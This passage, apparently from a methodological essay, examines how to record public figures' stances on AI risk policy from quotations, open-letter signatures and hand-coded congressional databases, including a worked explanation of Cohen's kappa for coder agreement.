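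Young defends guessing by arguing that a person's view can be clear even if no single quotation answers the question. For example, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had said that the bill would damage the startup ecosystem and might drive companies out of San Francisco, so Young thinks it is reasonable to show the firm as nearly certain that the bill would hamstring the industry. He was tempted to guess even for organizations with no relevant quotations, because they currently benefit from being vague. He decided against it because readers wouldn't expect a position to be pure guesswork.

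He has a point about vagueness. If a collection accepts only direct answers, a company that lobbies hard but words its statements carefully can stay off the chart. Young also wanted the site to show why people disagreed, which doesn't require every answer to be exact. Some people were confident that the bill would cover fewer than ten companies, and others that it would cover more than ten. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University, expected more than ten by 2029, partly because the bill covered more than language models and nobody knew how officials would calculate a model's training cost. Readers who saw his reasons could look at the cost rule themselves.

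Young also reports that people were wary of letting him make so many editorial decisions about what public figures think, and that he struggled to find a method all sides would consider fair. He offered to correct entries when the people concerned got in touch. If a journalist repeated an estimate as fact, he would consider that the journalist's error, which is reasonable but does little to help the person misrepresented. Several people solved the problem for him by posting statements specifically for the site to quote. Asking people for their views is slower than guessing, and busy or cautious people may not answer, but it produces the statement the collector needs.

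The unsigned web page *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* gives estimated answers that can go far beyond the quotations printed beneath them. Each answer is labeled "Clearly Stated," "Related Statement" or "Editors Estimate." Of the 22 answers on extinction, 14 are editors' estimates and only four are clearly stated. Sam Altman's answer is given as "very unlikely," based on the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement contains no probability. In an interview four months earlier, which AI Impacts quotes, Altman had described the bad case for AI as "lights out for all of us," but he gave no odds there either. On another question, whether humans have a moral duty to build superintelligence, the editors estimate the view of Antony Blinken, a former secretary of state, from a 2021 remark about keeping America's technological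 edge.

Even a rating marked as clearly stated can mislead. The page rates Yann LeCun "very unlikely" on government regulation of advanced models and marks this as clearly stated, because he called regulating research and development "incredibly counterproductive." In an April 2023 interview that AI Impacts quotes, LeCun makes the same objection but also says he is "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people." His position on regulating advanced models therefore depends on whether the question is about research or products.

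AI Impacts prints quotations with their sources and warns that the quotations may be outdated, lack context or misrepresent someone's views. It gives nobody a score, so there are no scores to add up, and readers have to judge for themselves how close each person comes to a given proposition.

A list of quotations still needs checking. The AI Impacts page, labelled an early draft that may contain errors, names Altman and Dario Amodei among the signers of the March 2023 letter that asked for a pause. This claim is doubtful and needs checking against the names on the letter before anyone repeats it, since both men signed the extinction statement two months later and the two documents are easy to confuse. The page of estimates attributes nearly the same sentence about openly released models to both Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023 and a US executive order from that October. The order is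 the likelier source because the sentence uses the order's own term, "dual-use foundation model."

Sourced quotations, with blanks where no statement was found, are the safest of these methods for counting positions. Estimates can help show where people in a debate disagree, as Young hoped, as long as nobody counts them with the direct answers. The twins are the hardest to defend, because their statements were made up and attributed to real people, and they were least reliable where the gaps were largest.

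### Old statements and changed positions

A real quotation may no longer reflect what the speaker thinks. In a 2018 book of interviews by Martin Ford, Yoshua Bengio said he was not concerned about warnings of an existential threat from superintelligent AI, and that such scenarios were "not compatible with how we build AI right now."

By 2023 Bengio had changed his position. He signed the pause letter that March, and in May he told the Financial Times that if experts disagree about whether AI could be dangerous, "we must act to protect ourselves." He also told a business conference that future systems could soon get out of control, according to *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future*, published by Mila, his research institute in Montreal. He thought machines as intelligent as people might be a few years or a few decades away, and that this uncertainty was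 a reason to prepare for the worst. He later signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A fellow signer, writing for RUSI, a British defense think tank, says that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have repeatedly warned of a risk of extinction.

A collector who stopped at the 2018 interview would list Bengio, one of the best-known supporters of a ban, among the people who dismiss the danger. Bengio was also more careful in the interview than a short clip would suggest. He limited his judgment to the science of the time and what he could foresee, and he said it was fine for some people to study the question. He was talking about risk, so the interview doesn't support an entry for his position on a ban.

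Altman changed his position on policy. On May 16, 2023, he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the government should consider licensing or registration for AI models above a certain capability threshold. On May 8, 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" to require advance approval from regulators, and that it was hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of state rules. R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from a think tank that wants light federal rules, contrasts the two hearings. The web page *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* wrongly dates the 2023 testimony to April 1.

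Only part of what Altman said in 2025 conflicts with what he said in 2023. A person can object to 50 state regimes and still want a single federal license. His remark about advance approval is much harder to reconcile with licensing, so his entry on licensing should move from "for" to "against" and show both dates.

The dates also suggest why Altman changed his position. R Street thinks the new administration was probably part of the reason. President Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. If so, Altman may have adjusted his public position to suit the new government without changing his mind about the technology. Dated statements can show when someone's public position changed, but they can't show whether the person's beliefs changed too.

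Old quotations aren't always out of date. LeCun dismissed the idea of a robot takeover in 2018, and in March 2023 he was still calling the problem of aligning AI "ridiculously overblown." It is harder to tell whether Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, changed his mind. In 2018 he put the probability of AI escaping control any time soon at "pretty low," and in 2023 he signed the pause letter. But in the same 2018 interview he also worried that people were giving machines more and more power without knowing how to solve the cybersecurity threats. He could have signed for that reason without changing his view of the risk that AI escapes control.

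Each entry needs the date of the statement and the date someone last searched for a newer one, so that readers can allow for later changes. AI Impacts' list, last edited in March 2024, still describes LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist, though he has since left to run AMI Labs.

The people quoted are often the first to notice when an entry is wrong or out of date, so a collection should make it easy for them to report errors and changes. YouCongress also lets them change or delete any of their quotations by email. That made sense for the digital twins, because the people had never said those words. For sourced quotations, the same policy would let Altman remove his Senate testimony from the collection. It is better to correct mistakes outright and to add a new position beside the old one, with its own date. Collectors shouldn't treat silence as approval, because most of the people listed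 may not know about their entries.

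## Open letters and signature lists as evidence

Signing an open letter is one of the clearest ways to take a public position. All signers put their names to the same dated text, and no one has to choose which part to quote. But signers are often calling for less than the headlines suggest, and some largely disagree with the letter they sign.

### The pause letter and its signers

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. According to Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023), the letter gathered more than 50,000 signatures in less than two months. The letter also makes a broader demand, in bold type, that developers build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident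 that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. This condition has no set duration, and each signature applies to both it and the pause.

Struckman and Kupiec, students at MIT, wanted to know why people had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signers with public addresses and to nearly every early signer at MIT. They received 37 responses and interviewed 21 signers, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

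Almost none of these signers had much hope that the letter would lead to a six-month pause, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of it warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line." Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

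Most of these signatories wanted to get somebody's attention. Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, even if none stopped. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was thinking of governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Baeza-Yates expected the famous names to make an impression on the public. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many tech leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

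James Koppel and Alessandro Perilli both signed the letter, though their views on policy were far apart. Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough to stop. Perilli, a technology executive, said the month after signing that he didn't "want OpenAI (or any other company) to stop doing what it's doing." Their signatures still put both men under "for" on a proposition about pausing. Perilli's should stay in the record because he gave it publicly, and his later remark should appear beside it.

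The survey can't show how many of the 50,000 signers disagreed with the letter. The survey emails went only to early signers, and only about a quarter got a response. The institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before publication, and people who found the letter later and signed unprompted may have been keener on a pause. Everyone who responded thought companies were developing AI too fast. A signature on the pause letter is probably good evidence of that belief, and weaker evidence that the signer wanted the pause.

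### One sentence about extinction

Two months later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its introduction, the statement was meant to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts take them seriously.

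The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI names no policy, so people who were building the technology could sign it. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others, according to Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) also lists Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and its co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah as signers. The organizers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

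The AI Impacts page that names Altman as a signer of the earlier pause letter is wrong. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) lists him among the industry leaders who chose not to sign it, and quotes his complaint that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause."

Readers misunderstood the statement even though it is only 22 words long. Vice described it as a warning that AI is as likely to cause extinction as pandemics and nuclear war are, but the statement ranks priorities and gives no probabilities. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that it was misleading to put AI on the same level as climate change and pandemics, though the statement doesn't mention climate change. Her main objection, that the danger from AI is hypothetical while other dangers are already hurting people, doesn't depend on that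 mistake.

A signature on this statement supports only the mildest proposition on the ladder, that reducing extinction risk should be a priority, so the entries for regulation, a pause and a ban stay blank.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released on October 22, 2025, names a policy. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and be able to control it, and until there is also "strong public buy-in." The release date is easy to get wrong because the institute's press release is now dated March 27, 2026, and its list of open letters gives September 22, 2025.

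The press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than Bostrom's definition, so signers asked for a prohibition that would take effect somewhat earlier than the word suggests.

Signers included Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. Transformer presents this range of signers as evidence of a growing coalition that reaches well into the religious right. It discloses that the institute donates to its publisher.

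The number of signatures reported for the superintelligence statement depends on the date and on who is counted. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reports more than 800 on the day of release, and The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports more than 1,000. Both figures count experts and public figures. The general public could also sign, and the Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signatures that same evening. By some point in 2026, the statement's counter had reached 134,015.

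All published signatures go through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. The Future of Life Institute reserves the word "verified" for people it has contacted directly or who have publicly announced their signature. The 134,015 signatories are therefore mostly people who filled in a form and confirmed an email address, so the total is a reasonable measure of how far the campaign has spread, but it doesn't show what experts think.

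The signers also describe what they signed in different ways. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a demand for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called building superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary," which sounds as if he would object even if both conditions were met. Both still count as "for" the conditional ban, because that is the text they signed. Moore's comment might justify a note under the permanent ban, but not recording a position for him there.

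Mark Beall also signed, which fills a gap in the record because his testimony to Congress had left his view of a ban open. His signature is consistent with his call for acceleration, which concerned only the race with China.

### Pause campaigners and accelerationists on one list

The Center for AI Safety organized a statement against a single company, Anthropic, that came out on November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing "to build it first," and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation." It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company."

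Much of the letter's case rests on Anthropic's decision in February to drop a commitment to pause its own development if it lacked adequate safety measures, which Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the letter is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and counted at least 80 signers on the first day. By November 24 there were more than 1,000, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Hendrycks runs the organization behind the statement.

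The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include three leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, and the programmer George Hotz also signed. Both are accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Other signatories include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

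People with such different aims could presumably sign because each could read the accusations in their own way. The Center for AI Safety objects that Anthropic lobbied to weaken bills in California and New York, while an accelerationist might read "self-serving regulation" as a complaint that Anthropic wants AI laws at all. The statement's only request is that people "reject" the company's attempt to gain power, which could mean not buying the shares, passing a law or complaining online.

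Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* nevertheless calls the people behind the statement a "shutdown faction" that wants to stop the race altogether. The article names Max Tegmark, Hendrycks, Soares and the leaders of the campaign group ControlAI, and leaves out Verdon and Hotz. The label fits several of the people named, but the evidence for that is in other things they have said and signed. Anyone who used this list to count supporters of a pause would wrongly include Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos.

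### Texts that more people can sign

An organizer who wants many signatures has to ask for less or word the request more carefully. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research automation. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the letter and explains how its wording helped. It asks for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. It uses "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown," which carry associations from past use. It also doesn't spell out the threat to human existence, so signers don't have to accept a particular view of the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

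Zvi notes that opponents ignored these distinctions almost at once. A supporter could make the same mistake by listing all 1,224 insiders who signed as wanting a slowdown. The letter is evidence only that they want a slowdown to be possible, though some of them surely do want one. A collector also can't assign every signature to a person, since 267 of the 1,134 signers on the public list on July 28 were anonymous.

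Negotiations over wording usually happen in private, but one became public in the same month, when economists were signing "We Must Act Now," a short statement about AI's effect on the economy. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who had also signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, wrote that he couldn't have signed the first draft and had helped to revise it. Noahpinion's *Why I didn't sign the "We Must Act Now" statement (yet)* guesses that Acemoglu contributed the line about steering AI "in a direction that complements humans," because he had argued for that for years. The blogger thinks steering is a bad idea, so if the guess is right, the line that persuaded Acemoglu to sign gave the blogger a reason not to.

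### ControlAI's lists of lawmakers

ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. In December 2024 it began writing to British parliamentarians, though it had no contacts among them. Its staff offer each one a briefing on extinction risk and then ask for a signature. Andrea (2026), the group's founder, writes that lawmakers often hadn't heard of the risk before the meeting and left as supporters.

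An evaluation of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author found 125 names on the British list by May 5, 2026. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A count from the website would differ slightly, because a copy of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has about 120 names and lists the MP Kim Johnson twice. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave the total as "more than 125."

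The British text first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, a reference to the 2023 statement. It then praises specialized AI for science and medicine and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security." Finally, it asks the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems."

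The signers don't ask for a prohibition. Strictly speaking, they don't assert that AI could cause extinction, only that eminent people have said so. Each signer's entry is "for" on binding regulation, with both bans left blank. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, told Ahmed that superintelligence poses an existential risk, but she also wants serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, so she doesn't fit well on a list of opponents of AI.

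ControlAI uses a stronger text elsewhere. The German version of its *Campaign Statement* calls for an international regime to "prohibit the development of superintelligent AI." It defines such AI as systems that can escape human oversight and upend international stability. Like Senator Sanders's definition, this one makes superintelligent AI hard to support. One sentence in the German text still begins "Canada should negotiate," evidently because somebody adapted the Canadian wording and missed a word. lgonza and the co-author also describe the Canadian campaign as one for prohibition.

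The German page shows one supporter, Matthias David Mieves. Someone who added him to the British list could announce that 126 lawmakers support a ban on superintelligence, but the texts would back that claim only for Mieves. The mistake is easy to make because ControlAI, the organizer, wants a prohibition everywhere. The signers don't necessarily share that aim.

### How the British campaign compares with others

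lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns that had asked people to add their names to something. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and counts ControlAI staff among its founders, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft. They disclose this and invite criticism. Two of the eight are little help in judging speed, because Greenpeace collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. The table shows the rest, with a yearly rate worked out from the evaluation's figures.

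| Campaign | What lawmakers did | Lawmakers | Time | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth, Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| ControlAI | Signed the statement on AI | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 17 |
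| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups | 375 or more | 40 years | 9 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | 130 or more at its peak | 15 years | 9 |

The evaluation concludes that ControlAI's recruitment was the fastest in the set or close to it, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. That ranking depends on counting all kinds of legislator together. The People's Pledge total includes only members of the House of Commons. ControlAI had recruited about 46 such members after 16 months, or roughly 35 a year, well under half the pledge's rate.

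The claim about resources is also too strong. About three people worked on ControlAI's British parliamentary outreach, but by the evaluation's own count Zero Hour had only one or two. Another comparison puts ControlAI's signers at 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians. That implies about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the size of the two Westminster houses combined, so the evaluation seems to count signers from the devolved legislatures but leave those legislatures out of the number of parliamentarians.

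Still, ControlAI started with much less support. When it began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, US Representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. The People's Pledge started with 61 percent of the public in favor of a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Friends of the Earth had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament and about 200,000 supporters writing letters, and the motion it promoted was easy for an MP to sign. Given these differences, 125 names is an impressive result for three people, even if it isn't clearly the fastest.

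It is harder to judge how difficult signing was for each person. The evaluation rates ControlAI's request as demanding, but signers were asking the government to keep a promise it had already made, which most members of the governing party could support without much discomfort. Co-sponsoring legislation is a stronger sign of commitment. In March 2026, 11 MPs co-sponsored an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, though ControlAI may not have asked every signer to co-sponsor it.

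The list also does not describe the government's position. ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers and peers, while AI companies concentrate on ministers. The evaluation counted 314 AI-related ministerial meetings over five quarters at the department for science and technology alone, and none was with ControlAI.

### Missing names

Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat* reports that when the 2023 extinction statement appeared, the Center for AI Safety specifically noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. For Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, the missing signature did reflect disagreement. He had recently written that the most common reaction of AI researchers to "these prophecies of doom is face palming." But that remark is the evidence of his disagreement, and the missing signature adds almost nothing to it.

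For most people, absence from a signature list can mean many things. The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* reported that Gary Marcus was also missing from the extinction statement, although he had just told the Senate that AI needed more regulation. He had signed the pause letter two months earlier, and in 2026 he signed the statement against Anthropic. Someone relying only on the extinction statement might have grouped him with LeCun.

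Hinton and Bengio both signed the extinction statement and the call for a prohibition, but neither is among the roughly 90 names on the page of the statement against Anthropic. They may be among the other 900 or so signers, they may not have wanted to single out one company, or they may not have been asked.

Few signature lists would reveal why the blogger behind Noahpinion did not sign "We Must Act Now." He found it almost empty of policy and worried that if the organizers later published specific proposals, people would associate him with those too, since few readers check who signed which document. The confusion over who signed the two letters of 2023 suggests that he was right to worry.

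A missing signature is more informative when the person definitely had the chance to sign. ControlAI comes closest to providing such cases. About 48.5 percent of the British politicians who met its staff and weren't already supporters went on to sign, so about half did not. Some of those who didn't sign presumably disagreed, and others may have been cautious or busy. The rate also doesn't apply to Parliament as a whole, because a politician who accepts a meeting about extinction is likely to be more open to the subject than one who ignores the email.

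Organizers rarely publish how many people they approached, so readers can't tell what share of those invited agreed to sign. If 800 public figures sign, that is 80% of those invited if the organizers asked 1,000 people, but only 4% if they asked 20,000. The mix of names on each list also depends partly on whom the organizers knew and whom they thought would impress readers. The Future of Life Institute invited prominent researchers to sign the pause letter before the public saw it, and it gathered commentators, clergy and royals for the call to prohibit superintelligence.

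## Sorting by hand

Someone has to assign each collected statement or signature to a category. Researchers call this coding, and the written rules for it make up a codebook. A good codebook defines each category and gives one example that belongs in it and one that seems to but doesn't. For the category "supports a pause," the rule might require a call for developers to stop some of their work. "Stop training bigger models" would qualify, but "This is all moving too fast" would not, since the speaker may only want more inspectors.

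Researchers use the Comparative Agendas Project's codebook to sort policy documents by subject so that they can compare countries. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) attributes the codebook's wide use partly to its clear concepts and to evidence that different coders apply it in the same way. But subjects are easier to code than positions, because a coder sorting by subject can put speeches for and against a ban on superintelligence in the same category and doesn't have to decide how hostile a worried remark is.

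### NOTUS's database of Congress

In 2026, Anusha Mathur, an assistant editor at the Washington news outlet NOTUS, sorted hundreds of members of Congress into "critical," "positive" and "mixed" on AI, using public statements and AI bills collected from as many members as possible. Members who had sponsored a bill for stronger safeguards or said something skeptical about AI usually went under "critical," and those who had argued for deregulation to advance AI usually went under "positive." "Mixed" was for members "truly in the center."

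Mathur's example of a skeptical remark comes from Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, who warned that without new rules on AI the executive branch could violate Americans' privacy. The positive example is an article by Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, who wanted permitting reform so that the country could build more AI infrastructure. A senator could want both privacy rules and quicker permits. Neither man was discussing AGI, so a coder couldn't use either example to fill in an entry on a pause or a ban.

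These rules leave much to the coder, as remarks from a House roundtable in April suggest. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction," but also said that AI wasn't going anywhere. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, was hopeful about economic growth and cures for diseases, but feared that in ten years Congress would find "the house is on fire." John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had judged the action immoral. His remark is skeptical of AI, but it would be odd to group him with people who want stronger safeguards, since he fears that moral limits on AI may be too strict.

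Mathur found enough material to sort 256 members of Congress. The party figures in the article (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to only 255, but a difference of one member changes none of the percentages by a full point. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical, with less than 15 percent of each party on the opposite side. That leaves more than a quarter of the Democrats as mixed. Congress has 535 voting seats, so these figures leave out slightly more than half of it.

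NOTUS concludes that views of AI in Congress "now largely track party lines." *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, describes two possible alliances that cross those lines. In one, progressive Democrats would join populist Republicans to curb the big technology companies and slow AI down. In the other, pragmatists from both parties would work to speed up AI adoption. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke separately at the same Washington event in September and both called for restrictions, which is some evidence for the populist alliance.

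Which account looks right depends on the question. On slowing development, the House leaders split by party. Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China," while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act immediately on "slowing things down." On whether federal law should override state AI laws, WYSO found House Republican leaders on one side and many Democrats and states'-rights Republicans on the other. NOTUS counts support for a bill that protects state AI laws as a sign that a member is critical of AI. A Republican who likes AI but distrusts federal power could therefore be placed in the same category as Sanders.

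Mathur calls the method "inherently subjective" and says very few members support or oppose AI unconditionally. Even Sanders, who sponsored a bill for a moratorium on AI data centers, said in a video that AI isn't inherently bad.

### Asking members to check their labels

Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their category. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements, so at most about one in five of the 256 members responded in either way. Most of the other labels are based only on what Mathur had already found.

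The Democrats' communications staff began calling, emailing and texting NOTUS almost at once. They said "critical" was an oversimplification because their senator or representative had a nuanced view and cared about innovation as well as protecting people. By the end, the "critical" category had a dozen fewer Democrats.

Dave Min of California was one of those who moved. Mathur had first labeled him critical because he said at the April roundtable that if Congress didn't start thinking properly about AI's challenges, "I fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands." After the email, Min sent a statement saying that AI was "unleashing tremendous innovation that is exciting in so many ways," and that it also created challenges, including safety concerns and effects on the workforce. Mathur switched him to "mixed."

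Moving a dozen Democrats out of the critical category visibly changed the headline result. After the changes, 60 percent of the 134 Democrats, or about 80 people, were counted as critical. Before them, the count would have been about 92, or 69 percent. Almost 70 percent of Republicans were positive, so the parties would have looked about equally united on opposite sides. With the changes, the Democrats looked noticeably more divided than the Republicans.

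Research on European parties suggests that asking people about their labels can make the labels more accurate. Voting advice applications are websites that ask voters about a few dozen policies and show them which parties or candidates come closest. One of them, euandi, has covered more than 400 parties in European elections. It invites each party to state its own positions, and then a team of experts on that country compares the answers with party documents and makes the final decision. *How voting advice applications can be used* (Ferreira da Silva, Reiljan and colleagues, 2021) compared euandi's placements with those from a separate survey of political experts. The two sets of placements correlated at about 0.75 on average, and they were closer for parties that had taken part in placing themselves. Parties that reply may also be easier to place, so their replies may not explain the whole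 difference.

Moderate answers also warrant suspicion, because they can benefit the person who gives them. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner et al., 2025) studied the Swiss application Smartvote, which scores most answers as 0 for "no," 25 for "rather no," 75 for "rather yes" and 100 for "yes." On each question, it squares the difference between the voter's score and the candidate's. A candidate who changes "yes" to "rather yes" moves slightly away from voters who said "yes," as the squared difference rises from 0 to 625, but much closer to voters who said "no," as it falls from 10,000 to 5,625.

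Candidates who gave moderate answers got significantly more recommendations. When the researchers simulated a whole party softening its answers, its share of the top recommendations rose by as much as 248 percent. No real party had done this, and members of Congress don't gain anything from Smartvote's formula. But they have other reasons to choose their words carefully. For example, rival political spending groups were preparing to reward or punish candidates over AI, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

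Nearly everyone who complained to NOTUS wanted to be classed as more positive about AI. Only one Democrat in the positive category objected. The only Republican request came from a staffer who said their boss was very positive about AI, not mixed. If Mathur had made random mistakes, more complaints should have come from Republicans and from members who wanted to look tougher. Mathur's explanation is that some Democrats are uncomfortable seeming fully anti-AI.

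The rules could also have produced this pattern. A Democrat only had to support more safeguards to count as critical. "Critical" suggests hostility, so members who like AI and want it regulated had good reason to object. Republicans had less reason to object, because although none of those Mathur talked to opposed all regulation, a Republican could accept some rules and still count as positive.

Min's two statements don't really conflict. In both, he wants Congress to deal with AI's challenges proactively, but he doesn't name a policy in either. If Mathur had been coding the proposition "Governments should impose binding regulation on advanced AI" from these statements alone, he would have left Min's entry blank both before and after the email. The main difference is that the later statement includes praise for AI, so the email probably changed the tone of Min's record more than it corrected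 a mistake about his views. Other members may have had stronger cases for a correction.

Collectors can get most of the benefit of asking with less risk. They can ask anyone who disputes a label to point to a bill, a vote or a statement from before the inquiry, and change the label only if the new evidence fits the rule better. A statement written in reply to the email would still go into the record, with its own date. NOTUS was right to publish the number of Democrats who moved, because outsiders could not otherwise have worked out how much the replies mattered.

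### Would a second coder agree?

Mathur sorted the members alone, so it is impossible to say how many of the 256 labels another careful reader would have changed. The standard way to find out is for two people to code the same statements separately and count how often they agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people assigning labels at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

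kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two coders sort 100 legislators, and each puts 50 under "critical," 30 under "mixed" and 20 under "positive." If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would choose "critical" for the same person 25 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5). They would both choose "mixed" 9 percent of the time and "positive" 4 percent, for an expected agreement of 38 percent. If they agree on 80 of the 100, kappa is (0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or 0.68. Under a common guideline, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement, though the paper that proposed it gave no evidence for those cutoffs.

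The correction matters most when nearly everyone belongs in one category, as they might on a question that few legislators have addressed. Suppose each coder finds that 90 of the 100 have taken no position on a ban and 10 have, and the coders again agree on 80. Expected agreement is now 82 percent, so kappa is about −0.11. All 80 agreements are on people with no position. The coders' two lists of people who have taken one have no names in common, which the 80 percent figure alone would not show.

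Kappa also counts every disagreement equally, although confusing "critical" with "mixed" is a smaller mistake than confusing "critical" with "positive." A weighted version can count the larger mistake double. For the coders who scored 0.68, weighted kappa would be 0.76 if all 20 disagreements were between neighboring categories, and 0.51 if all 20 were between "critical" and "positive."

Neither NOTUS nor Amram's *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026) reports an agreement figure. Amram's post, which builds on the model-coded study *What Washington Says About AGI*, gives members of Congress letter grades for how seriously they take catastrophic risk from AI. A language model drafted the grades, and Amram then checked those of nearly all the senators and made a few changes. This check is worth doing, but it isn't independent coding, because a checker who has already seen a grade is more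 likely to accept it.

Researchers in other areas do report agreement. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Its two authors and a language model each sorted the same random sample of 50 answers by subject. Agreement among the three was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows for more than two coders. A database like Mathur's would probably score lower, because it is harder to decide whether a legislator is critical of AI than whether an answer is about health care.

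A second coder could still sort 50 members of Congress fairly quickly. With the same percentages as in the invented case, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.68 would run from about 0.50 to 0.86. That is wide, but narrow enough for readers to judge whether the categories were usable at all.

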